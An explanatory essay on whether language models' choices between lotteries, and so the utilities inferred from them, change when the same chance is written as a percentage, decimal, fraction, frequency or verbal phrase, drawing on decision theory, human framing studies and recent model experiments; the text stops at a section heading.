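# Do language models choose differently between lotteries when the same chances are written in another form?

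## What does it take to read a utility off choices between lotteries?

In decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a particular agent. Decision theorists usually infer utilities from the agent's choices between lotteries rather than asking for them outright. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated chance. Researchers now apply the same method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researcher offers a model a choice between a sure payment and a gamble, repeats the question with different numbers, and works out from the model's picks what each payment is worth to it.

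A model's utility can be read off its choices between lotteries only if those choices depend on the chances and the prizes, and not on the probability format, which is the form in which a chance is written. "30%", "3 in 10" and "30 winning cards in a deck of 100" are three formats for the same chance. If a model gambles with the first format but chooses the safer option with the second, its choices imply two different utilities for the same payment, and they give no reason to prefer either one.

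### Expected value and expected utility

A lottery that pays $20 with a 50% chance and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10. The expected value is the average payoff, with each payoff weighted by its chance. A risk-neutral agent ranks lotteries by expected value alone, so it chooses this lottery over a sure $9 but chooses a sure $11 over the lottery.

Plenty of sensible agents would take the $9, or even $8. Expected utility allows for this because it averages the utilities of the outcomes instead of the payoffs. Suppose an agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.6 for $8 and 1 for $20. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for the sure $8, so the agent takes the $8 even though it is $2 less than the lottery pays on average. Expected utility does not require caution, though. If the agent's utility for $8 were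 0.3, it would choose the lottery.

Those utilities came out of thin air. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which an agent's choices supply them. The lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) give the theorem in its compact modern form. Fix a finite set of prizes and consider an agent's ranking of all the probability distributions over them. Some utility function on the prizes reproduces that ranking, by way of expected utility, if and only if the ranking has four properties:

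- It is complete: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- It is transitive: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- It satisfies independence: a preference between two lotteries survives when the experimenter mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- It is Archimedean (many authors say "continuous"): if A is better than B and B better than C, then some mixture of A and C that is mostly A beats B, and some mixture that is mostly C loses to it. No prize is infinitely good or bad.

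Most experiments on models guarantee completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* points out that if a preference is nothing more than a choice, an agent that must choose automatically has a preference about everything. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" is such an agent. It can still fail to satisfy the other three properties.

The choices determine the utility function except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves all the choices unchanged. A utility of 0.6 for $8 therefore means nothing by itself, but ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful. In the example above, going from nothing to $8 adds one and a half times as much utility as going from $8 to $20 (0.6 against 0.4), and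 that ratio is the same on every permissible scale.

### The standard gamble and its reverse

The freedom to choose a zero and a unit is what makes the simplest measuring procedure work. Decision theorists call it the standard gamble, and it goes like this:

1. Choose a worst and a best outcome. Set u(worst) = 0 and u(best) = 1. This settles the scale.
2. Choose a middling outcome m. Offer the agent m for sure, or a lottery that yields the best outcome with chance p and the worst outcome otherwise.
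3. Vary p. With p near 1 the agent takes the lottery, and with p near 0 it takes m. Somewhere in between lies a value of p at which the agent finds the two equally good.
4. At that value the expected utilities are equal, so u(m) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If $0 has utility 0 and $20 has utility 1, the utility of an amount m between them is the chance of winning $20, and otherwise nothing, that the agent finds exactly as good as a sure m. An agent that is indifferent between a sure $8 and a 60% chance of $20 has u($8) = 0.6. Finding the matching chances for $4, $12 and $16 gives more points on the utility curve.

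One question in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asks for the win probability that makes a lottery paying $3.00 or nothing worth exactly as much as a guaranteed $0.30. A risk-neutral respondent answers 10%. Someone who answers 20% has a utility of 0.2 for $0.30, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $3.00 has utility 1.

The experimenter can also reverse the procedure, fixing the chance and varying the sure amount until the agent is indifferent between that amount and the lottery. That amount is the lottery's certainty equivalent. For a lottery between the best and worst outcomes with chance p of the best, the calculation gives u(certainty equivalent) = p.

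Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, put this version to language models. Their basic lottery pays 20 units of a game currency with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is a sure amount between 5 and 15 units, in steps of one. They presented each of the eleven choices 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, well short of the expected value of 10, which makes it risk-averse. If its choices follow expected utility at all, then 7.57 units lie halfway up its utility scale between 0 and 20. The later GPT-5.6 came out at 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as perfect risk neutrality. (The missing half unit is probably an effect of the whole-number steps: a model that gambles against a sure 9 and accepts a sure 10 switches somewhere around 9.5.)

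Such a curve does not show why an agent turns down the gamble. The agent might dislike risk, or it might have little use for a second ten units once it has the first ten. Mikaelson and colleagues say they did not try to separate these two explanations, or to establish that the models have coherent utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility combines both in one curve, which summarizes choices under risk and does not measure how much the agent would want the prize if no risk were involved.

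Language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that a model produces its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The same prompt can therefore yield "gamble" on one run and "sure amount" on the next, which is why the experiment above needed 50 repeats. In practice, the experimenter treats the model as indifferent at the point where it takes each option half the time.

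Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gives a standard way of modelling this. For two options L and M with expected utilities EU(L) and EU(M), the chance that the agent picks L is

P(L over M) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (EU(L) − EU(M)))).

The number α measures how closely the choices track expected utility. At α = 0 the agent picks either option with equal probability, and as α grows it almost always picks the one with higher expected utility. When the two expected utilities are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half for any α, so the point where the agent is equally likely to pick either option shows where it is indifferent, even if its choices are noisy.

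That holds only if the agent has no separate leaning towards one kind of option. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fit a similar curve to models' choices but add a constant inside the exponential to represent a taste for or against gambling that doesn't depend on the amounts. If that constant isn't zero, the halfway point differs from the point of true indifference, and the measured utility is off by a corresponding amount. Mikaelson and colleagues presented the options in random order for most of their tasks, which corrects for a leaning towards whichever option comes first but not for a leaning towards sure things.

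### Roulette lotteries and horse lotteries

All the lotteries so far have had their chances written into the question, but most real decisions don't come with stated chances. In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed a framework that covers both cases, which Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023) reconstruct in *About Subjective Probability*. A roulette lottery, also called an objective lottery in this literature, has chances that anyone could check by spinning the wheel often enough. A horse lottery pays according to which horse wins a race, and the agent isn't told the probability of each horse winning. In Anscombe and Aumann's construction, the winning horse determines which roulette lottery the agent gets, and that lottery determines the prize.

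Having both kinds of lottery helps because a choice involving only a horse lottery depends on two unknowns, the agent's utilities and its probability for the horse. Suppose an agent finds a sure $8 exactly as good as a ticket that pays $20 if a certain horse wins. With u($0) = 0 and u($20) = 1, this shows only that u($8) equals the agent's probability that the horse wins. Both could be 0.6 or both could be 0.4, so this choice alone can't distinguish an agent who is optimistic about the horse from one who values $8 less.

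Roulette lotteries, which have stated chances, make it possible to separate the agent's utilities from its probabilities. If a standard gamble with stated chances gives u($8) = 0.6, that value doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of the horse, so the agent's probability for the horse on the ticket must be 0.6. Anscombe and Aumann define this probability more directly, as the roulette chance of the best prize that the agent finds exactly as good as a ticket paying the best prize if that horse wins. They assumed expected utility for roulette lotteries and added two conditions, that improving the prize attached to some horse never makes the whole bet worse and that the agent doesn't care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. In the form that later became standard, the agent's choices then determine its probabilities uniquely, and its utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

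Helzner shows that beliefs and utilities are also hard to separate when measured in language models. When the choices involve only events without stated chances, a change in the estimated beliefs can almost entirely compensate for a change in the estimated utilities, so different combinations of the two fit the choices almost equally well. Objective lotteries, whose chances are stated, solve this in principle if there are at least as many suitably different lotteries as outcomes. In practice, the gain can be tiny. In Helzner's simulations, including objective lotteries narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1% when the total number of choices was held equal.

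For an example of horse lotteries in work on models, consider the prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). Each describes a case and an event, gives no chance for the event, and asks the model for both a probability and a decision. One version presents the decision as a bookmaker's bet, another as a contract on a trading desk, a third as a choice between a flat fee and payment only on success. If a model's decision changed from the bookmaker to the trading desk, the cause might be a different belief about the event or a different response to the same belief. An objective lottery removes the first possibility, provided the model takes the stated chance at face value. That makes it the cleaner instrument for studying format. (A phrase such as "likely" is an awkward case, because it describes the chance and still leaves the number to the reader.)

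### Where the wording comes in

None of the four properties in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem mentions wording, because they apply to a ranking of probability distributions. "A 30% chance of $20" and "a 3 in 10 chance of $20" describe the same distribution, so the theorem's notation cannot express a preference for one over the other.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, stated the missing assumption explicitly. They called it invariance, the requirement that different representations of the same choice problem yield the same preference. They list it alongside transitivity, dominance (never choose an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none) and cancellation, their name for the idea behind independence. Theorists had challenged cancellation for decades, but everyone accepted invariance, so much so that theorists "tacitly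 assumed" it when they characterised the options and seldom stated it as an axiom that an experiment could test.

Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, made the same observation using a term from logic, extensionality, which means that an agent's choice depends on the set of available options and not on how that set is described. His example is a shopper whose income doubles on the same day that all prices double. The shopper can still afford exactly the same baskets, and economists assume the shopper will buy the same one, even though the description of the budget in dollars has changed completely.

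People do not reliably behave this way. Both papers report an experiment in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. All were given the same statistics, but some read them as survival rates and others as death rates, and subtracting either rate from 100 gives the other. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 247 respondents who read survival rates preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Arrow reports that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read survival rates and 50% when they read death rates.

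With a human subject an experimenter can at least set a real roulette wheel on the table. In the experiments at issue here, a language model gets text and nothing else. Its choices are in the first instance choices between strings of characters, and someone has to justify treating them as choices between lotteries. The condition that justifies it can be written out. Let L and M be lotteries, let f and g be probability formats, and let f(L) be the text that describes L in format f. Description invariance holds if, for every L and M and every pair of formats,

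P(the model chooses f(L) over f(M)) = P(the model chooses g(L) over g(M)).

If format doesn't affect choice, the choice probability depends only on the lotteries L and M. The experimenter can then drop the formats f and g from the notation and apply the theorems to a single ranking of lotteries. Otherwise, each format produces its own set of choices, which may have its own utility function or none. In a standard gamble, only one of the two options involves chance, so any distortion from the format affects only that option and directly changes the utility the experimenter infers.

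Both sides of the equation are probabilities, which an experiment can only estimate from observed frequencies. If a model's true chance of gambling is one half in both formats and the experimenter runs each prompt 50 times, the two frequencies will typically differ by about 10 percentage points through sampling alone, so a smaller gap is no evidence of a format effect.

The equation is also stricter than the standard gamble requires. A model might follow expected utility closely when it reads percentages and loosely when it reads fractions, so that α is high in one format and low in the other, while its utilities stay the same. Its choice probabilities would then differ between formats nearly everywhere, but they would cross one half at the same point, so the standard gamble would give the same utility. The equation can therefore fail without affecting the measured utility, which changes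 only if the crossing point moves.

Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways an agent could satisfy invariance. It could translate every description into one standard form before evaluating the options. Or it could rank options by expected value, which gives the same answer for survival rates and death rates without translating one into the other. When the format of the probabilities varies, the second way also requires translation, because an agent has to turn "3 in 10" into a number before it can multiply by it.

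### Conditions that are easy to confuse with it

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, holds that preferences can be represented as maximizing a utility only if they satisfy both description invariance and procedure invariance, the condition that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same ranking. Choosing between two bets and putting a price on each are different procedures, even if the bets are worded identically. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, one bet offered an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips. Players chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the first demanded a higher price for the second. The two procedures described above can also give inconsistent results. If a model's certainty equivalent for a 50% chance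 of $20 is $7, then a standard gamble on $7 should give 50%. Any other result violates procedure invariance, even though the format hasn't changed.

Independence, by contrast, relates choices between different lotteries. An agent that prefers a sure $8 to a 50% chance of $20 should also prefer a 10% chance of $8 to a 5% chance of $20, because the second pair is the first pair with a 90% chance of nothing mixed into each option. An agent that takes a sure thing whenever there is one and otherwise maximizes expected value will choose the $8 in the first pair and the chance of $20 in the second. This violates independence, but the agent can make the same choices in every format. An agent with u($8) = 0.6 when it reads percentages and u($8) = 0.4 when it reads fractions violates description invariance, even though it maximizes expected utility within each format.

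Tak and colleagues tested language models on four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and found that models did better when they could reason before answering. Their paper treats insensitivity to framing and to the way of asking as part of what a coherent preference is, but none of the four tests checks for it. A model like the second agent above could pass all four in percentages and again in fractions, yet have a different utility in each format.

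Another assumption is that compound lotteries can be reduced to simple ones. For example, a 50% chance of receiving a ticket that itself has a 60% chance of paying $20 comes to a 30% chance of $20, so the reduction principle requires an agent to find the two equally good. Modern textbook versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also build in this assumption, because they treat both lotteries as the same distribution over prizes. But the lotteries differ in more than wording, since the first involves two draws and the second only one. An agent might understand both descriptions perfectly and still dislike the extra draw, so a test of format alone keeps the number of draws the same in both texts.

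## Do choices change when the same number is written as a percentage, a decimal, a fraction or a frequency?

Writing "30%" as "0.30", "3/10" or "3 in 10" leaves the chance, the prize and the number of draws unchanged, which makes it the cleanest available test of description invariance. If a model's choices change when "likely" replaces "70%", the model may only have interpreted "likely" as a different number. Replacing a survival rate with a death rate changes the number in the text and draws attention to a different event. But 30% and 3/10 are equal, so a model that chooses differently when one replaces the other has either failed to connect the two expressions or responded to something other than the chance.

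The forms must express exactly the same chance, though, which limits the chances an experimenter can use. "1 in 7" is about 14.3%, not 14%, and that difference could justify a different choice when two lotteries are almost equally attractive. Frequencies also differ because "You win 3 in 10 times" may suggest a series of plays, and a gamble is less risky if the wins and losses can average out. A shift between percentages, decimals and fractions would therefore be harder to attribute to a difference in meaning than a shift between any of them and a frequency.

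### People and large numbers

Psychologists have known for decades that people respond to the numbers used to express a chance. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) let subjects win $1 whenever they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl. Subjects often chose a bowl with more red beans but a smaller proportion of them, a tendency psychologists call the ratio bias. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007) report in *Innumeracy and incentives* that 61% of subjects preferred a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance, and 40% preferred even a 7-in-100 chance.

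One bowl really was better in those choices, so they don't isolate the effect of format, but they do show that the larger number can outweigh a real difference in the chance. A 1992 experiment by Kirkpatrick and Epstein, which Dale and colleagues also describe, came closer to isolating format. Participants could try to win $8 by drawing from a small urn with a 1-in-10 chance or, for 10 cents, from a large urn with a 10-in-100 chance. The small urn was worth 80 cents on average and the large one 70 cents after the 10-cent charge, yet a substantial fraction of the participants paid for the large one.

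Dale and colleagues pointed out that in these designs a careless participant could only err in the direction of the bias. They gave students 300 choices between an urn of 10 marbles and an urn of 100. In half of the choices, on average, the proportion of red marbles was one, two or three percentage points lower in the large urn, and in the rest it was higher. Students picked the better urn 59.0% of the time when it was the small one and 75.5% of the time when it was the large one. They were therefore biased towards the large urn, but they still made errors 24.5% of the time when the large urn was better. Across both cases, they chose the large urn about 58% of the time, against 50% for someone who ignores the size of the urn. The bias is therefore much smaller than it would seem if all of the 41% error rate for the small urn were attributed to it. Paying students for each red marble improved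 their accuracy without reducing the bias, which is another sign that carelessness and bias are separate.

Format has also affected human judgments when the chance was exactly the same. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) showed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists case summaries of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians who read that a patient's chance of violence was "2 out of 10" perceived a much higher risk than those who read "20%". A follow-up, *Communicating Violence Risk*, reports that clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely".

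Slovic and colleagues think frequencies have this effect because they evoke more frightening images. Reading "20 out of 100 patients" can make someone picture those 20 patients. If they are right, there's little reason to expect the same effect in the main experiment on language models, where the outcome is a small win in a made-up currency.

### Five wordings of one gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues ran that experiment in 2026. They used the gamble from the previous section, a 50% chance of 20 Tokens (the made-up currency), against the same eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15. They fitted a curve to the 550 answers, 50 for each amount, to get one certainty equivalent. They then repeated the procedure with other versions of the prompt.

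Five of the versions differ in how they state the options:

- The base prompt gives percentages for both outcomes, "50% chance of receiving 20 Tokens" and the same for 0 Tokens.
- Another gives only the percentage for winning and adds "otherwise 0 Tokens".
- A third uses decimals, with "0.50 probability" in place of "50% chance".
- The frequency version reads "5 in 10 times you receive 20 Tokens", with a matching clause for 0 Tokens.
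- The last keeps the percentages and writes the sure amount as a "100% chance" of receiving it.

Only the decimals and the frequencies change the probability format of the gamble. None of the five uses a fraction.

These wordings are among what Mikaelson and colleagues call structural variants, which are changes to the text meant to keep its information intact. Some put the two options into a bulleted list, a table or a block of computer code. Others add or remove sentences of instruction. Most rewrite the instructions in a different tone, such as that of a legal document, a drill sergeant or a game show host. Each variant changes only one thing about the base prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues report 37 structural variants, but their appendix lists only 31 prompts, including the base prompt.

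They tried these variants on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, using each provider's default reasoning setting. They also added sentences that shouldn't affect a settled preference, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a note that a financial adviser will review the answer. In other variants, they kept the text the same but swapped the order of the options, presented the eleven sure amounts together instead of separately, or asked for the answer in another form. The results below are in Tokens.

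| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Rewording (80%) | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence (80%) | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Form of answer | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

The row for repeating the same prompt gives a standard deviation, which measures sampling variability. Every other row gives the difference between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents. For rewordings and added sentences, that difference covers only the 80% of versions with the least variation, so a few odd prompts can't dominate the result.

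All of these figures measure spread, so a larger figure means a less stable model. Claude Opus 5 has the largest spread in every row, which makes it the least stable, but Mikaelson and colleagues write that it is substantially more stable than the others on both measures. This is almost certainly a slip, because two sentences later they say that the other three models have near-zero instability. The slip is easy to make because they call the spread itself "stability".

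Rewording made practically no measurable difference for those three models. For Opus 5, it moved the certainty equivalent by up to 0.860 Tokens, nearly 9% of the gamble's expected value of 10. A shift of that size isn't unusual for Opus 5, since swapping the order of the two options moved the certainty equivalent by 0.950 Tokens.

### How much of the spread is noise?

Some of the 0.860 would appear even if rewording had no effect, because each certainty equivalent is estimated from answers that vary at random. Estimates from 37 identical prompts would also differ, and the published figures are enough to calculate roughly how much.

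1. Mikaelson and colleagues obtained the 0.312 by taking the standard error of a certainty equivalent, which is the typical size of its random error, and multiplying it by the square root of the number of repeats. With 50 repeats, the standard error is 0.312 / √50 = 0.044 Tokens.
2. Suppose all 37 prompts have the same true certainty equivalent and their errors follow a normal distribution. The highest of 37 such estimates typically exceeds the lowest by about 4.3 standard errors, which comes to 0.19 Tokens.
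3. The 0.860, however, leaves out a fifth of the prompts. The middle 80% of a normal distribution spans about 2.6 standard errors, or 0.11 Tokens, and this is the fairer comparison.

The middle range of 0.860 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.34 Tokens across the prompts, which is between seven and eight times the 0.044 expected from random error. Random error therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variance, and nearly all of the spread comes from the prompts.

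This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and about equally large for every prompt, and that the relevant number of repeats is 50. If the right number is 550, for all the answers behind one certainty equivalent, there is even less noise and the conclusion is stronger. The conclusion is weaker if some rewordings make Opus 5 much more erratic than the base prompt does. As a separate check on the noise, Mikaelson and colleagues ran a related test with the same currency and put the certainty equivalent of Opus 5 at 9.10, with a 95% interval from 8.96 to 9.20, which implies a standard error of about 0.06. Noise of that size would give a middle range of about 0.16 Tokens, still less than a fifth of the observed one.

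So Opus 5 does respond to something in the rewordings. It doesn't follow that it responds to the probability format.

### What is inside the pooled figure

The spread of 0.860 pools all the structural variants. Of the 30 departures from the base prompt in the appendix, 18 change the tone of the instructions and only two change the format of the gamble's chances. Opus 5 could give identical answers for percentages, decimals and frequencies and still have a spread of 0.860 because its answers vary with tone, such as that of a game show host or a drill sergeant.

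Some of the variants aren't pure rewordings, either. Two of them add the sentence "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens", which the base prompt lacks and which would probably make a cautious model gamble more. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested realistic scenarios as well as abstract bets, and found that in some of these scenarios an added sentence of this kind caused most of the instability.

Pooling also makes the good results less informative. If "least variance" means what it seems to, the 80% rule leaves out the six or so prompts, of 31, whose certainty equivalents lie furthest from the rest. The decimal and frequency prompts could both be among them, so GPT-5.6 Sol could gamble much more readily at "5 in 10 times" than at "50%" and still get a zero for rewording. It probably doesn't, given how little anything else in the table affects it, but the zero doesn't exclude the possibility.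 Certainty equivalents for each of the five wordings would show whether it does, and the experiment must have produced them.

The zeros may also be inexact because the sure amounts go up in steps of one Token. A model that switches cleanly between 9 and 10 gets the same estimate, about 9.5, whether its true point of indifference is 9.1 or 9.9. In the related test, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 9.02 to 9.98, almost the whole gap between neighbouring amounts. Opus 5 switches more gradually, so even a small shift changes how often it takes the sure amount, which makes the experiment more sensitive for it than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

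This is unlikely to explain the entire difference between Opus 5 and the others. A spread of 0.860 Tokens would go undetected only if it fell entirely between two consecutive whole amounts, which would happen about one time in seven if its position were random. It is unlikely that this happened with three models. But a spread of 0.2 or 0.3 Tokens would go undetected more often than not.

### Fifty per cent is the easiest case

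Every gamble in the stability experiment has even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that people do not respond linearly to probabilities and that, if models do not either, tests in the middle of the range will miss much of the nonlinearity. They also point out that very small chances of extreme outcomes matter most for safety.

Even odds are an especially easy test of format. "50%", "0.50" and "5 in 10" are all familiar ways to write "half". If the newer models are steady because they calculate the expected value, as Mikaelson and colleagues suspect, this gamble requires about the simplest calculation possible, half of 20. Confusing the chance of winning with the chance of losing also has no effect, because both are 50%. A chance of 0.4% leaves more room for error. It can be written as "0.004", "1/250", "4 in 1,000" or "1 in 250", with numbers ranging from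 0.004 to 1,000, and a misplaced zero changes the chance tenfold.

The format of a small risk affects how large it seems to people. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* tested ways of stating risks as small as 1 in 10,000. The same risk seemed lowest as a percentage, higher as "x out of 100", higher again as "x out of 1000", and highest as "1 in x". Readers also disagreed least about percentages. The study measured how large a risk seems, not choices between lotteries, but if models have absorbed the human pattern, they should choose a lottery more often when its chance of a prize is written as 1 in 250 than when it is written as 0.4%.

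Most experiments that give models uneven odds vary something other than the numerical format. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) covers chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in scenarios where a model gives high-stakes advice. It compares "80% chance of success" with "20% chance of not succeeding". These are equivalent, but they differ both in the number and in whether they mention success or its absence, so either change, or both, could cause a difference in the advice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives 20 models choices that include some less round chances, such as 33% against 34%. It varies the order of the options, the use of gains or losses, and whether the model sees stated chances or a record of past payoffs. It does not compare different numerical formats for the same stated chance.

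### Decimals and fractions in a test of choosing against pricing

One experiment did use both decimals and fractions at uneven odds, though it was designed to test whether models show preference reversals, the pattern from the Las Vegas casino in which people choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Its design was registered in advance, and it consisted of 25,920 separate calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

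The experiment had 28 pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a higher chance of a smaller prize and the other a lower chance of a larger prize. For example, a pair might set an 80% chance of $10 against a 25% chance of $32, each with an expected value of $8. The model had to choose between the two bets, name a selling price for the safer one, and name a selling price for the riskier one, each in a separate conversation. Eight more pairs, in which one bet was plainly better, tested whether the models could compare bets at all.

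The prompts came in three versions. The main version wrote the chances as decimals. Another wrote them as fractions and set them out in bullet points. The remaining version used decimals again but described the model as already owning a bet. Each question went to each model ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest. (That accounts for the total: 36 pairs × 3 questions × 3 versions × 4 models × 2 settings × 10 repeats = 25,920.)

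To measure disagreement, let c be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and let v be the probability that the safer bet gets the higher price when one draws a price for each bet at random from the model's answers. Ties count as half. The inconsistency rate is then

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v.

The first term covers choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher, the usual human reversal. The second covers the opposite combination. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

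With decimals, the average disagreement rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, but it would produce both kinds of disagreement equally often. The models showed the kind typical of humans far more often than the other, at 38.9% against 9.5% on the lowest setting and 25.4% against 5.3% on the highest. They also did well on pairs where one bet was plainly better, so they weren't simply unable to compare gambles.

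For each pair of bets, the gap between c and v is the lowest possible rate of disagreement between the observed choices and prices, however they are matched. This gap averaged 34.2% at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. With only ten repeats, chance would produce some gap, but even for a model that chose and priced entirely at random, it would average about 16%.

A model could produce these results even if it prefers the same bet when choosing and when pricing, as long as its prices are more erratic than its choices. Suppose a model mildly prefers the safer bet throughout. It chooses that bet 82% of the time, but its prices are so scattered that the safer bet gets the higher price only 52.5% of the time. The formula then gives 0.82 × 0.475 = 39% for the human type of reversal and 0.18 × 0.525 = 9% for the opposite type, almost exactly the averages at the lowest setting. The averages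 therefore can't distinguish this pattern from a true reversal. To do that, one would have to count the pairs in which the riskier bet gets the higher price more than half the time. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) addresses the same problem in research on people, where economists have long compared the frequencies of the two kinds of disagreement.

Either way, the result concerns procedure invariance, because the inconsistency rate compares choosing with pricing inside one format. The rate could be identical for decimals and fractions even if the format had a large effect on choices. For example, a model might gamble more when it reads fractions and raise its prices for risky bets to match, leaving the rate unchanged. The rate could also differ between formats because the prices became more scattered, even if the choices stayed the same.

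A test of description invariance would instead compare how often a model chooses the safer bet of a given pair in decimals and in fractions. The experiment collected the answers needed for this comparison, but ten choices per format are far too few to test a single pair, because chance alone can easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points. Averaging over the 28 pairs reduces the standard error of the difference to about 4 points for one model at one reasoning setting, so an average shift of 8 or 9 points towards the safer bet would be detectable. However, the bullet points appear only in the fraction prompts and could shift choices by themselves.

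## What happens when a phrase such as "likely" replaces the number?

Unlike "3/10", a phrase such as "likely" isn't equal to any number. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" for chances anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The reading also depends on the subject, because people take the same phrase to mean a higher chance when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. So if a model gambles at "70%" but turns the gamble down at "likely", there are several possible causes:

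- **A different reading.** The model takes "likely" to mean 60%, say, so the two texts describe different lotteries.
- **A dislike of vagueness.** The model takes "likely" to mean about 70% but marks the lottery down because the exact chance is unknown. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Expected utility has no room for it, but it is a response to missing information, which the number supplies and the phrase doesn't.
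- **A true format effect.** The model is sure that "likely" means 70%, and the word still changes its choice. "Unlikely", for instance, draws attention to losing, while "25%" draws attention to winning.

Separating these causes takes at least two measurements. The first is the number the model gives when asked what the phrase means. The second is the phrase's matching probability, which is the numerical chance that makes the chooser indifferent between a lottery described with that number and one that offers the same prize but is described with the phrase. Anscombe and Aumann defined an agent's probability that a horse will win a race in the same way, and Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, apply the method to events such as a change in a stock index. Because both lotteries offer the same prize, the result doesn't depend on how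 risk-averse the chooser is. But it reflects both how the chooser interprets the phrase and any dislike of its vagueness. If a model gives 70% as the meaning of "likely" but has a matching probability of 55%, its interpretation of the phrase can't explain the 15-point difference.

### People ask less for "likely" than for "75%"

In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) ran an experiment with 200 people in the UK. Each participant picked a lottery ticket from each of five urns. Each ticket paid either 200 pence or nothing. Before learning the result, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer then drew a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer exceeded that price. To learn the chance of winning, 51 participants saw a number, while the other 149 read phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change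 uses in its reports.

| Number | Phrase | Average price with the number (pence) | Average price with the phrase (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | exceptionally unlikely | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| 25% | unlikely | 97.8 | 89.3 |
| 50% | about as likely as not | 120.5 | 109.0 |
| 75% | likely | 153.8 | 140.3 |
| 99% | virtually certain | 173.4 | 163.2 |

The phrases brought lower prices everywhere except at the bottom, though the gaps at 50%, 75% and 99% pass a significance test only at the lenient 10% level. (The prices are also a rough measure. Participants asked about 75 pence for a ticket that was worth 2 pence on average.)

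Part of the gap could arise because people read the phrases as different numbers from those intended. After the five rounds, the phrase group said what number each phrase meant to them. Their answers for "likely" ranged from 25% to 100% and averaged 69.5%. Bodenberger and Thommes repeated the comparison using only participants whose number was close to the intended one, matching them by age and gender with people who had read numbers. For "likely", this left 61 of the 149, all of whom had put it between 75% and 80%. They still asked 23.5 pence less than people who had read "75%". For "about as likely as not", the difference was 13.9 pence, and for the other three phrases there was no reliable difference.

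Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the remaining gap to ambiguity aversion, since someone who translates "likely" as 75% still can't be sure that's right. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 44 pence. The full group read "likely" as less than 75% on average, so removing the people who misread it should have narrowed the gap, but it grew from 13.4 pence to 23.5, probably by chance. The experiment supports some discount for vagueness in the middle and upper range, but doesn't establish how large it is.

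### What models say the phrases mean

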